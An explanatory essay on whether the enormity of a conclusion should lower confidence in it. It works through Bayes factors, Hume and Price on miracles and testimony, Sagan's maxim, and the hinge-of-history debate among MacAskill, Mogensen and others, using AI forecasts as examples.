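# Should the enormity of a conclusion lower our confidence in it?

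## What an enormous conclusion is, and what its size could affect

Some arguments end in conclusions that would matter more than almost anything else if true, such as the claim that people alive this century will decide the future of humanity. Some philosophers, forecasters and charitable donors think the size of such a conclusion is a reason to doubt it. Others think this doubt is a prejudice that could lead people to ignore something important.

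In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that people could build AI this century that is advanced enough to set off an explosion in productivity. Soon afterwards, people might be able to start sending out spacecraft to settle the galaxy, and whoever directed the expansion might fix the values of those settlements for billions of years. Before he changed his mind, Karnofsky was sceptical of arguments like this for many years, and he thinks the biggest reason for his scepticism was probably how "wild" the conclusion seemed. The odds of living at such a moment looked infinitesimal, and it seemed much more likely that somebody was having delusions of grandeur.

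The reaction was not foolish, but a person who has it may be objecting that the claim is big, that it is unlikely, that it sounds like science fiction, or that taking it seriously would demand a lot.

### Enormity, improbability, strangeness and cost

The enormity of a conclusion is how much would be at stake, for good or ill, if it were true. This is separate from how likely the conclusion is to be true, and a conclusion can easily be high in one and low in the other.

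The fate of the Earth is one example. The Sun slowly brightens because its core contracts and grows denser as it fuses hydrogen, which speeds up the fusion. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) used a three-dimensional climate model to estimate how long plants could survive this brightening. At one extreme, the weathering of rocks removes carbon dioxide from the air fast enough to hold the temperature steady, and plants eventually starve for lack of carbon dioxide. At the other, carbon dioxide stays constant and plants eventually overheat. On the most generous assumptions, plants die out in both cases a little over 1.8 billion years from now, at about the time Earth would lose its oceans to space.

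Scientists have disagreed for decades about when Earth will become uninhabitable. Haqq-Misra and Wolf recount that a 1982 estimate put the biosphere's remaining life at 100 million years, and a 1992 estimate put it at 900 million or more. *The Solar System* (2024), an overview of the planets' formation and future, predicts that the oceans will boil in one to two billion years. Technology or evolution might help life hold on longer, but nobody in the dispute doubts that an unaided Earth will eventually become uninhabitable. It is hard to think of a bigger loss or a better-supported long-range forecast.

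A shuffled pack of cards shows the reverse, an outcome that is extremely improbable but has no important consequences. The probability of any particular order is 1 in 52 × 51 × 50 and so on down to 1, or about 1 in 10^68. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, uses this example to argue that a tiny probability beforehand does not rule out confidence afterwards. Once the cards are dealt face up, you should be fairly confident that they are in the order they appear to be in.

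Strangeness is a separate property. Einstein's general theory of relativity made the odd but correct prediction that a massive body such as the Sun deflects light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* recounts that the physics community was surprised when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the effect during the eclipse of 1919. Still, people feel a strong pull to judge a claim improbable because it sounds unlike anything familiar, a habit some writers call the absurdity heuristic.

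Karnofsky eventually stopped relying on how wild a view of humanity's future seemed, because every view he considered seemed wild. Suppose people need another 100,000 years, rather than a century or so, to become able to spread through the galaxy. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, the difference is less than a pixel wide, so people alive now would still be living at the edge of an extraordinary transition. Being sure that people will never spread through the galaxy takes remarkable confidence about the limits of technology or about human extinction. If every available view is wild, we can't use wildness to choose between them. This seems right, but it leaves open how probable each view is, and Karnofsky grants that the slower timetable is less urgent for people living today.

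Claims also differ in how much a person would have to give up by taking them seriously. No one alive has to give up anything because the Sun is brightening. Taking the hinge of history hypothesis seriously, the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live, could require a large sacrifice. MacAskill examines it because it bears on whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for later. At a real return of 5 percent a year, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold. A donor who spends today gives up that growth, and one who resists the hypothesis may really be objecting to that loss. Small claims can also require large sacrifices. A surveyor's report that one house stands on unstable ground matters little to the world but may ruin the owner.

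### Credence, evidence and expected value

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 percent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 that it will.

Philosophers often tie credences to betting. On the simplest version of the idea, a person with a credence of 0.8 in rain should find it acceptable to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. But a person's behaviour doesn't always reveal her credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who so dislikes the anxiety of betting that she rightly refuses even a cheap ticket on something she is very confident about. Similarly, people who decline to act on an enormous conclusion may or may not think it false.

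A prior is a credence before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. What carries a person from one to the other is the Bayes factor: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

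posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with mortality figures. Of roughly 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, so the prior odds of dying that year for an American picked at random were 2.4 to 272.6, or about 1 to 114. Suppose you learn that the person was 75 or older. About 57 percent of those who died were that old, compared with 5.6 percent of those who lived, so the evidence is about ten times more probable if the person died than if they lived. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio, called the Bayes factor, gives odds of about 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8 percent.

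The evidence was fairly strong, but death remained unlikely because the prior was low. If the prior had been 1 in 100 million, the same Bayes factor would have raised the probability of death to only about 1 in 10 million.

The calculation does not include how much is at stake. This person's death would matter enormously to his daughter and hardly at all to an actuary who had never met him, but if they have the same information, they should both arrive at 8 percent.

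Size does affect expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In MacAskill's example, you can use some resources now to do 1 unit of good, or pass them to someone in the future who has a 50 percent chance of doing 2 units with them and a 50 percent chance of doing half a unit. Passing them on has an expected value of (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25, so it is the better choice. If the chance of the better outcome were only 10 percent, the expected value would be (0.1 × 2) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.65, and using them yourself would be better.

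Expected value is probability multiplied by value, so a large enough value can make up for a small probability. A 1 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of good has an expected value of 10 units. This is why some people may want to act on an enormous conclusion even if they think it is probably false, and why others distrust the method. The extreme case is Pascal's mugging, where a tiny probability of vast value seems to determine what one should do.

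### What high stakes could change

High stakes could change the probability of a claim, the evidence people require before they call it known, or the action they should take.

Suppose a walker picks a mushroom and is 95 percent confident that it is an edible kind. She will probably say she knows what it is if she only wants to write its name in her notebook. If she plans to fry it for her children, she will be slower to say so, and she shouldn't fry it. Her evidence is the same in both cases, and so is the 1 in 20 chance that she is wrong. The higher stakes change only what she should do and, perhaps, the standard for "knowing". Philosophers dispute whether that standard rises or people just become warier of claiming knowledge.

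Most accounts of belief agree that the 95 percent should not change. Armendt (2009), in *Stakes and Beliefs*, explores the less common idea that the strength of a single belief may vary with what the believer takes to be at stake. He means stakes that depend on whether the belief is true. Enormity is of this kind, since an asteroid on course for Earth will do its damage whatever anyone believes about it. The stakes in Pascal's wager, which argues for believing in God because belief may earn an infinite reward, depend instead on whether a person holds the belief.

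The enormity of a conclusion can still affect its probability, but only through the prior or the Bayes factor, because the odds formula has no term for stakes.

The size of a conclusion could affect its prior probability if conclusions of that size also describe something rare. If trillions of people live after us, only a tiny fraction of people can be among the million most influential, so the claim that you are one of that million starts out improbable, just as a claim to hold the winning lottery ticket does. The rarity of the position makes the claim improbable. A conclusion about the fate of the Earth under a brightening Sun is just as enormous, but it can be true without anyone occupying an unusual place in history.

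The size of a conclusion could also affect our confidence in it through the Bayes factor. If people often come up with persuasive arguments for enormous conclusions that are false, then meeting one more persuasive argument is weak evidence. MacAskill returns to his pack of cards here. If a pack is dealt out in perfect order, suit by suit, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it. That order is no more improbable than any other particular order, but an unshuffled pack would have looked exactly like that. He calls such a result "fishy", meaning that some rival explanation is not wildly improbable and would make the result likely. For an enormous conclusion, the rival explanation is that somebody has reasoned badly.

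So a claim's size may be a clue that the claim is improbable or that the argument for it contains an error. The strength of this clue varies between claims, and anyone who cites it ought to be able to explain why size is a clue in that particular case.

Most disputes about enormity confuse probability, the standard for knowledge and the choice of action. One example is *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a user called XiXiDu. It proposed demanding "particular proof" in some cases and discounting seemingly absurd consequences when no such proof was available, which sounds like a proposal about evidence, or perhaps about probability. But XiXiDu then explained that the worry was the scope of the consequences of being wrong, and had little to do with how weird the conclusions were. Later in the discussion, the proposal became to be "risk averse"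 about actions above a certain scope, which is a rule for choosing what to do.

Commenters replied with other proposals. One wanted to cap how good or bad any outcome could count as, so that nobody could dominate a decision by naming a bigger number. Another suggested setting priors so that larger threats are less probable. The cap changes only the values in the calculation, while the priors change only the probabilities, and someone could accept either proposal and reject the other. Neither settles how much evidence someone would need to justify a claim to know something.

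A person can easily keep these matters apart. Someone who insures her house against fire thinks a fire is unlikely and wouldn't claim to know that one was coming, but she pays the premium anyway. The fact that the house probably won't burn down is no objection to the policy.

Some people think the enormity of a conclusion is a reason to doubt it. MacAskill applies this view to the hinge of history, arguing that anyone whose reasoning leads to such a momentous conclusion should think it more likely that the reasoning has gone wrong than that the conclusion is true. Others think such doubt is a bias. In their view, people recoil from enormous conclusions largely because they cannot picture them, and being unable to picture something is poor evidence that it is false.

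The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has moved towards the second view, at least about his own reactions. When he first heard of the risk of catastrophe from AI, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but at a gut level he still expected normality. At the time he took this as an important sign that he ought to be more sceptical of the argument. By 2023 he was giving it less weight, though he still thought that gut feelings could carry information. One of his reasons was that many people know they will die but do not feel it until a doctor shows them the scans, and the missing feeling was never much evidence that they would live. The example shows that gut feelings can mislead, but not that his was wrong about AI, because the evidence that people die is overwhelming, whereas the strength of the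 evidence for an AI catastrophe is disputed.

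## Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

People who doubt an enormous conclusion often appeal to the maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979), while discussing levitation, alien spacecraft and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary".

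The maxim is true if an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very large Bayes factor. But a claim can be enormous without having a very low prior. Ordinary events can also provide extraordinary evidence in this sense, such as a stranger telling you her name, since she would be very unlikely to give that particular name if it weren't hers.

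### From Hume to Sagan

The maxim grew out of eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that we trust witnesses only because we have learned from experience that they usually tell the truth. When a witness reports something we have rarely or never seen, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of how the world normally works. Hume advised deducting the weaker body of experience from the stronger and believing only as much as the remainder supports. If a man says he saw a corpse come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the man is lying or mistaken, or that the corpse revived, and he rejects whichever would be "the greater miracle".

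Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe that water could turn solid. The prince had never been in a freezing climate, so the reports didn't contradict his experience, but they were so unlike anything he knew that Hume thought he was right to demand strong testimony. The prince reasoned well but reached a false conclusion, and anyone who follows the maxim runs the same risk.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace expressed the idea in terms of probability in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, early in the nineteenth century. He wrote that more extraordinary events need stronger proof, because witnesses can lie or be fooled, and the less probable an event is, the more likely those explanations become relative to the report being true. In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof. According to Skepticblog's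 *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012), many sources treat Sagan's version as a paraphrase of Truzzi's.

The odds formula makes the maxim precise. If a claim starts with a probability of one in a million, the evidence must be about a million times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false to raise the claim's probability to 50 percent. Reaching 95 percent requires this ratio, called the Bayes factor, to be about 19 million. A claim that starts at one in ten needs a factor of only 9 to reach 50 percent. This arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish which claims start out so improbable or how strong a given piece of evidence is.

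### Price's newspaper and lottery

Richard Price, a Welsh minister who had edited Thomas Bayes's work on probability, replied to Hume in 1767. The philosopher John Earman reprints the reply in *Hume's Abject Failure* and tests it with modern probability theory.

Price pointed out that newspapers mostly print uncommon things, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or a man struck dead by lightning. Suppose a newspaper is right about such stories two times in three. It would be a mistake to reject nine of them because each event is much rarer than a false report, since about six are true. The point is even clearer with a lottery, where the odds against any particular result are huge and we rightly believe the first person who tells us what it was.

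Laplace later worked through an example of this kind. Someone draws one ticket from a thousand, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that it was number 79. The prior odds that it was 79 are 1 to 999. If 79 was drawn, the probability that she says so is 0.9. If it wasn't, she has to make a mistake and pick 79 from the 999 wrong numbers, which has a probability of 0.1 ÷ 999, or about 1 in 10,000. Her announcement therefore has a Bayes factor of about 9,000, and the posterior odds are 9 to 1. She is 90 percent likely to be right, so the improbability of the number does not make her report less reliable than usual.

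The lottery example refutes Hume's maxim if we read the maxim as an instruction to compare how rare an event is with how often witnesses err. It doesn't refute the Bayesian version, because the lottery result did need strong evidence and the witness's report provided it.

But Price went too far when he claimed that if a witness is honest but mistaken one time in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 that whatever she reports is true, even if she reports that someone drew the one black ball from a heap with 99 white ones. Earman shows that this kind of reasoning fails. If the ball was white and the witness misperceives it, "black" is the only wrong answer she can give. So the Bayes factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which raises the odds that the ball was black from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, and the report is only about 8 percent likely to be true.

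The improbability of an event weakens a report of it when mistakes tend to produce that same report, but hardly matters when mistakes are spread over many possible reports. This problem doesn't affect Price's newspaper, because its score of two in three comes from checking stories about uncommon events and so already accounts for their rarity. Nobody can give a similar score to arguments that people alive today will settle humanity's whole future, because most of those conclusions can't be checked yet.

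Price recognised that some reports deserve extra suspicion. He wrote that we would immediately believe a report that ticket 1500 came first in a lottery, but would hesitate if the report named ticket 1. The two results are equally improbable, but people enjoy amazing others and may invent a story to do it. Laplace calculated how much a motive to lie can matter. In his example, a witness announces that number 79 was drawn. If the witness stands to gain money from 79 and would name it in one of every nine false announcements, the probability that it was drawn falls from 90 percent to 7.5 percent.

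### What "extraordinary" can mean

Deming thinks scientists use the maxim to dismiss work that is merely unfamiliar. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cold period. They had found glass and carbon spherules and unusual amounts of iridium in sediments of that age. Critics replied that such an extraordinary claim required extraordinary evidence, and warned that "spectacular stories" used up science's credibility.

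Truzzi called something extraordinary when it is unexpected, so what counts as extraordinary varies from person to person. For Laplace, an extraordinary event belongs to a class containing very few of the possible outcomes. A hundred heads in a row is extraordinary because far fewer sequences are orderly than jumbled. Deming prefers a definition he attributes to Hume, that a claim is extraordinary only if a massive number of observations directly contradict it. The claim that a piece of lead will hang in the air unsupported is extraordinary in this sense. Deming argues that the claim that a heavy machine could fly never was, because the stones everyone had seen fall had no engines or wings and so did not directly contradict it.

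This definition is too narrow. Hume called the freezing of water "extraordinary", though it contradicted nothing the prince had seen. A claim can also have a low prior without any observation against it. If I guess that a stranger's phone number ends in 4417, my guess has a prior of about 1 in 10,000, even though nobody has seen that number end in anything else.

Deming also holds that it would take a million and one observations of floating lead to outweigh a million observations of falling lead. Like Hume, he is subtracting one count from the other. The lottery shows why this is a mistake, since one report can outweigh a great deal of contrary experience if a false report of that kind would be rare enough. Deming says of cold fusion that changing one detail of an experiment makes past failures irrelevant, but then an inventor could escape any record of failure by changing one setting.

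He is right, though, that novelty and strangeness are not enough to make a claim extraordinary. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* gives the example of Julius Caesar's last breath. It sounds incredible that the air you just breathed in probably contains a molecule from that breath, but a little textbook knowledge is enough to support the claim. A breath holds roughly 10^22 molecules and the atmosphere roughly 10^44, so if Caesar's breath has mixed evenly through the atmosphere, each of your breaths should contain about one molecule from it.

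None of these definitions mentions how much is at stake.

### Unlikely outcomes and suspicious ones

Price hesitated over ticket number 1, although number 1500 was just as improbable. The philosopher Paul Horwich gave an explanation in 1982. In passages quoted in *Probability and Surprising Events* (2014), he argues that an event is surprising only if it was very improbable given what we believed about the circumstances, and its occurrence makes those beliefs much less credible. *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) describes the second condition as requiring an alternative account of the circumstances that is not itself extremely improbable and that makes the event more probable.

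This is the idea behind MacAskill's "fishy" pack of cards. A fair shuffle gives any particular order a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67. Suppose that before the deal you think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that nobody shuffled the pack and it is still in factory order, suit by suit.

If the cards come out in exactly that order, the Bayes factor in favour of an unshuffled pack is 8 × 10^67. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by this gives posterior odds of about 8 × 10^64 to 1 that nobody shuffled. Even if you had thought the chance of an unshuffled pack was one in a trillion, the odds would still be more than 10^55 to 1.

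Now suppose the cards come out in a jumble, which rules out the factory order. You might still think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheat arranged the pack in advance. But if you have no idea which order a cheat would want, this jumble is just as probable with a cheat as with an honest shuffle. The Bayes factor is 1, so the probability of a cheat stays at 1 in 1,000. Both deals are equally improbable under a fair shuffle, but only the ordered one gives you a reason to doubt that the shuffle was fair.

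A pattern is suspicious only if something other than chance might have produced it. Laplace imagined finding letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". He wrote that we would conclude somebody had arranged them, but would have no reason to suspect this if no language used that word.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good account of surprise. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, argue that a surprising fact must be both unexpected and significant to the person, perhaps for personal or moral reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* defends the view that even such a run of heads should surprise nobody. These disputes don't affect the calculation. Someone who thought beforehand that the coin had a one-in-a-million chance of being two-headed should be almost certain of it after 92 heads, whether or not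 she is surprised, because a fair coin had less than 1 chance in 10^27 of landing that way.

When an argument reaches an enormous conclusion, the main alternative explanation to the conclusion being true is that the reasoning is bad. How suspicious we should be therefore depends on how often bad reasoning leads to conclusions of that kind, and we can't work that out from the conclusion's size alone.

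### When size lowers the prior

In some fields, the size of a predicted event is evidence about how likely it is, because people have counted how often events of each size occur. Seismologists have found that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, a pattern called the Gutenberg–Richter law. The world has roughly one earthquake a year of magnitude 8 or more, about ten of magnitude 7 or more and about a hundred of magnitude 6 or more. A prediction that a given region will have an earthquake of at least magnitude 8 next month should therefore have a prior probability about a hundred times lower than a prediction of at least magnitude 6 there.

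Even here the law may not hold at the extremes. If it did, we would expect an earthquake of magnitude 10 about once a century, but the largest on record, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of about 9.5, and there may be no fault long enough to produce a 10.

The law works because there are thousands of earthquakes to count, an agreed scale for measuring them, and a common process behind the large and small ones. We have nothing comparable for the great turning points in human history. The usual examples are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which are too few to fit a curve to, and there is no agreed unit for comparing their size. A sceptic who insists that a change twice as large must be half as probable therefore has no basis for choosing a half over a tenth.

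For some events, smaller versions are no more common than large ones. A brightening Sun won't boil one ocean without boiling the others, so the enormity of losing them all is no reason to lower our confidence that it will happen.

The size of a claim can also matter because of who is making it. Laplace imagined a witness who wants to impress people by announcing that the highest number in an urn was drawn. Suppose the witness gives a false report one time in ten and names the highest number in half of those false reports. With 1,000 numbers in the urn, the announcement has about a 1.8 percent chance of being true. With a million numbers, the chance is about 1 in 56,000. It falls because adding numbers makes the highest one less likely to be drawn, but doesn't make the witness less likely to announce it falsely. Laplace used this argument against people who promise an infinity of happy lives.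 The argument assumes that the witness has a motive to exaggerate, so it doesn't apply to someone who would have been just as happy to report a small number.

When there is no law relating the size of events to their frequency, and no known motive to exaggerate, we can't assign a prior probability to a claim from its size alone. The prior might still be very low, but the sceptic needs another reason for saying so.

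### The "too wild" reaction

Sceptics often have another reason, even if they haven't put it into words. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers people who can't find a flaw in an argument but feel that its conclusion is "just too wild". He suggests that they usually have in mind "some salient way of looking at things" that makes the conclusion look very unlikely. Their way of looking at things may be oversimplified, but it is relevant.

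One of his examples is a founder who says her startup will be the next Google. There are huge numbers of startups, and almost none become anything like Google, even among those whose founders were sure they would. Another is the prediction that college will be obsolete in ten years, when it has lasted for hundreds. In both cases the reaction gives us a prior, and we can then ask what evidence might overcome it, such as something the founder's startup has that the others lacked.

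This is a helpful way to treat the reaction, because it turns a feeling into a reference class that people can argue about. But an enormous conclusion usually fits several reference classes. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15 to 30 percent. Someone who treats this century as a random draw from tens of millions might start below 1 in 10 million, and would need a Bayes factor of about 1.8 million to reach even 15 percent. Karnofsky argues that about 1 in 1,000 is a fairer prior, since we live so early in any long future and civilisation has developed so fast. Reaching 15 percent from that prior takes a Bayes factor of about 180.

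A narrower claim can have a much higher prior. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He cites a report by Open Philanthropy, the funder he then helped to run, which deliberately ignored almost everything about AI except how long and how hard people had been trying to build it. The report's best guess was a 20 percent chance of artificial general intelligence, a similar idea, by 2100. Going from 20 percent to two-thirds takes a Bayes factor of only 8. Someone who calls AI forecasts "too wild" may be doubting the claim about the century or the claim about the technology, and it takes far stronger evidence to answer the first doubt than the second.

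Karnofsky also warns against scepticism that is too general. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. This is a good objection to refusing to consider evidence, but not to starting with a low prior. Someone with a winning lottery ticket is right to assume she has lost until she sees the numbers, and her low prior does no harm as long as she is willing to check.

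### How common is strong evidence?

Mark Xu argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that we all the time come across evidence strong enough to establish a claim that starts at one in a million. When someone once asked his name, he said "Mark Xu". The prior odds that a person has that name are, generously, 1 to 1,000,000. Xu guesses that afterwards his listener would happily have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence had that name on it. If so, his answer had a Bayes factor of 20 million.

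The number is easy to reproduce, though some commenters thought it was a trick. Suppose one stranger in twenty gives a false name and picks it at random from a million possibilities. The chance that someone who isn't called Mark Xu will say "Mark Xu" is 1 in 20 million. The evidence is strong because a liar would probably have given a different name. The same reasoning applies to Laplace's lottery, with tickets in place of names.

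A stranger's word is not always enough evidence for his name. One commenter said he would be suspicious if the stranger had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister of Singapore. If one false name in a thousand is "Lee Kuan Yew", the same arithmetic gives a lower Bayes factor of 20,000. With the same prior, the posterior odds that the stranger is telling the truth are 1 to 50.

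Informal arguments about the future look more like the second introduction. Their Bayes factor depends on how often people would produce an equally persuasive argument if the conclusion were false. Suppose people produce such an argument for every true conclusion and for one false conclusion in ten. Then hearing the argument has a Bayes factor of 10, which raises a claim's probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. For a Bayes factor of a million, people could produce an argument that good for no more than one false conclusion in a million. People who want to work on something important go looking for enormous conclusions, so I doubt that their mistakes are nearly that rare or spread that thinly across false conclusions.

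Another commenter, Marcello Herreshoff, pointed out that strong evidence for an improbable idea more often makes it worth considering than nearly certain. If one person in a thousand carried a perfect forgery of someone else's driving licence, you couldn't be more than 99.9 percent sure of anyone's name from their licence, however long you looked at it. Similarly, rereading a persuasive argument can't rule out a mistake, because a flawed argument could be just as persuasive.

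More arguments can help if they are independent. Suppose an urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who is right nine times in ten says that the white ball was drawn. She is probably wrong. But if four such witnesses agree, and each looked for herself, their Bayes factors multiply to 6,561 and the white ball becomes about 87 percent probable. The Bayes factors of four essays predicting the same future can rarely be multiplied this way, because the essayists have usually read one another and share assumptions. The data scientist Satvik Beri, replying to Xu, said that a major cause of overconfidence is that people add up many small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them.

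Beri also disputed Xu's example of stock trading, in which Xu thought it might be fairly easy to get enough evidence to believe that you are among the top 1 percent of traders. Beri answered that even a year of excellent returns shows little, because markets can favour one strategy for a long time, which can make an average trader look brilliant. Beri added that studies have found no correlation between hedge funds' results over five years and their results the year after.

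Strong evidence about the future is still possible. A theory that correctly predicted, in advance and in detail, several developments that would be very unlikely if its rivals were true would have a large Bayes factor, because a false theory would seldom get them all right. An argument that only explains what everyone already knew has not been tested in this way.

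## How likely is it that we live at an exceptional moment?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought humanity was passing through its most dangerous few centuries, and that if it survived them, its descendants could spread through the galaxy. Parfit barely argued for this claim. MacAskill set out arguments on both sides and concluded that it is quite unlikely to be true.

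Two views of the future would support Parfit's claim. The first is that people now have the power to destroy themselves, but will be much safer within a few centuries, once they have grown wiser or settled other planets. The second is that people will soon invent a technology, most likely AI smarter than humans, that lets whoever controls it fix civilisation's values permanently. MacAskill's main argument sets aside the details of both views. He works out how improbable the conclusion was to begin with, then asks whether informal arguments could be strong enough to overcome that improbability.

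### A random draw from everyone who will ever live

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He measures a person's influence by how much good she could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future, but had no way of knowing this, would not count as influential.

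He sets the prior using what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the self-sampling assumption, the principle that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the people in your reference class. If n people ever live and m of them have some property, your prior for having that property is m/n. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing else about herself should start with a credence of 100 in 5.4 million that she is among the 100 funniest.

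MacAskill then estimates how many people there will be. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. With a billion people per century, ten thousand trillion people are still to come. If humanity also settles 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with as many people at each, the total rises to a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If there are only a hundred trillion people, it is one in a hundred million.

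Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that barely reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The arguments that we live at the hinge of history are informal and mostly concern events that haven't happened yet. He sees no reason to give them much more weight than a barely significant trial, let alone 3 million times more.

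A footnote in his working paper wrongly defines the Bayes factor as the probability that the hypothesis is true given the evidence, divided by the probability that it is false given the evidence. That ratio is the posterior odds. His figure of 10 million is correct only under the usual definition of the Bayes factor.

An earlier version, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), directly estimates the Bayes factor. MacAskill suggests that people in one of every hundred other centuries would have seen signs as impressive as those at the true hinge. He considers this conservative, since the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars might all have qualified. In the third century BC, the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Even if people at the true hinge were certain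 to see signs of it, a false alarm rate of one in a hundred gives a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

This estimate depends on how we describe the signs. People in many centuries have had reason to feel that everything was at stake, but weapons that might kill most of humanity have existed in very few. A more specific description makes false alarms rarer and the Bayes factor larger. But anyone who chooses the description after looking at the present can make the factor as large as they like.

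MacAskill also thinks that our impression is more likely to come from flawed reasoning than to be true. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that we reason badly here, and that bad reasoning leads to the hinge conclusion one time in ten. Then there is a 1 percent chance that we reach the conclusion by mistake. If the prior is one in a hundred million, this is about a million times the chance that we reach it by good reasoning because it is true. But if the prior is 1 in 20, the conclusion is more than four times as likely to be true as mistaken. The suspicion of error therefore depends mostly on the low prior, and this prior has been the main target of MacAskill's critics.

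### Mogensen's correction

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's hypothesis differs from Parfit's. Parfit called our time decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version includes the claim that vast numbers of people will come after us. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity would survive, and preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

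Mogensen suggests replacing the claim that the future population will be astronomical with the claim that its expected size is. Someone who thinks humanity may soon die out can accept this, because a modest chance of a vast population is enough to make the expected number vast. But the prior then needs a different calculation. Let N be the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions. For any given N, the prior for being among the million most influential of them is 1/N. If we are unsure what N is, we have to average 1/N over the possibilities:

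prior = E(1/N), not 1/E(N)

Here E means the expected value. The two formulas can give very different answers. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, and a 90 percent chance that a trillion trillion people are still to come. In the first case N is 7,700, so that case contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior. The second case adds almost nothing. Dividing 1 by the average of N instead gives about one in a million trillion, which is too low by a factor of more than ten trillion. This happens because long futures dominate the average of N but barely affect the average of 1/N. The prior can't fall below 1 in 77,000, whatever we assume about the other 90 percent.

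Mogensen's correction is mathematically right, but it helps believers in the hinge less than its size suggests. Getting from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 still takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600. Nearly all of the prior in this example also comes from the case in which nobody lives after us. If a trillion trillion people do follow, the chance that we are among the most influential million is as small as MacAskill said. In a March 2020 note added to his 2019 post, MacAskill had already limited his argument to the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. The correction leaves that combined claim just as improbable, and Parfit's admirers generally believe both parts of it, at least if people act wisely.

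It does rule out inferring a low risk of extinction from the low prior. Someone who thinks this generation has a 10 percent chance of being the last has good reason to work on reducing the risk, and the self-sampling assumption doesn't count against her.

Mogensen also considers comparing ourselves with people in the past. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. He thinks this does little to help MacAskill, because nobody can pass resources back to the dead and MacAskill believes people today are more influential than anyone before them.

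### Are we surprisingly influential or surprisingly early?

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris disagrees with MacAskill about where the improbability lies. He thinks most of it comes from our living so early in history, which anyone who expects a vast future must already accept. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance that a random one of them is among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion, yet we would be among them. Roughly a tenth of everyone born so far is alive today, so belonging to the most influential generation would be only about ten times as surprising as being this early.

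This reply works only if early people are especially likely to be influential, and there are some reasons to think so. While everyone lives on one planet, a single disaster could kill them all. Once people have settled distant galaxies, most settlements will be too far apart to endanger one another.

Shlegeris also concludes that if being early is so surprising, we should suspect that we aren't early, either because the future will be short or because we live in a computer simulation of an early period. The case for a short future is a version of the doomsday argument, which treats our low birth rank as evidence that few people will follow us. MacAskill avoids it with the self-indication assumption, on which your existence is evidence that many people exist. A future with a thousand times as many people makes our early position a thousand times less probable, but this assumption makes that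 future a thousand times more probable, so the two effects cancel. Avoiding the doomsday argument doesn't settle whether we are unusually influential.

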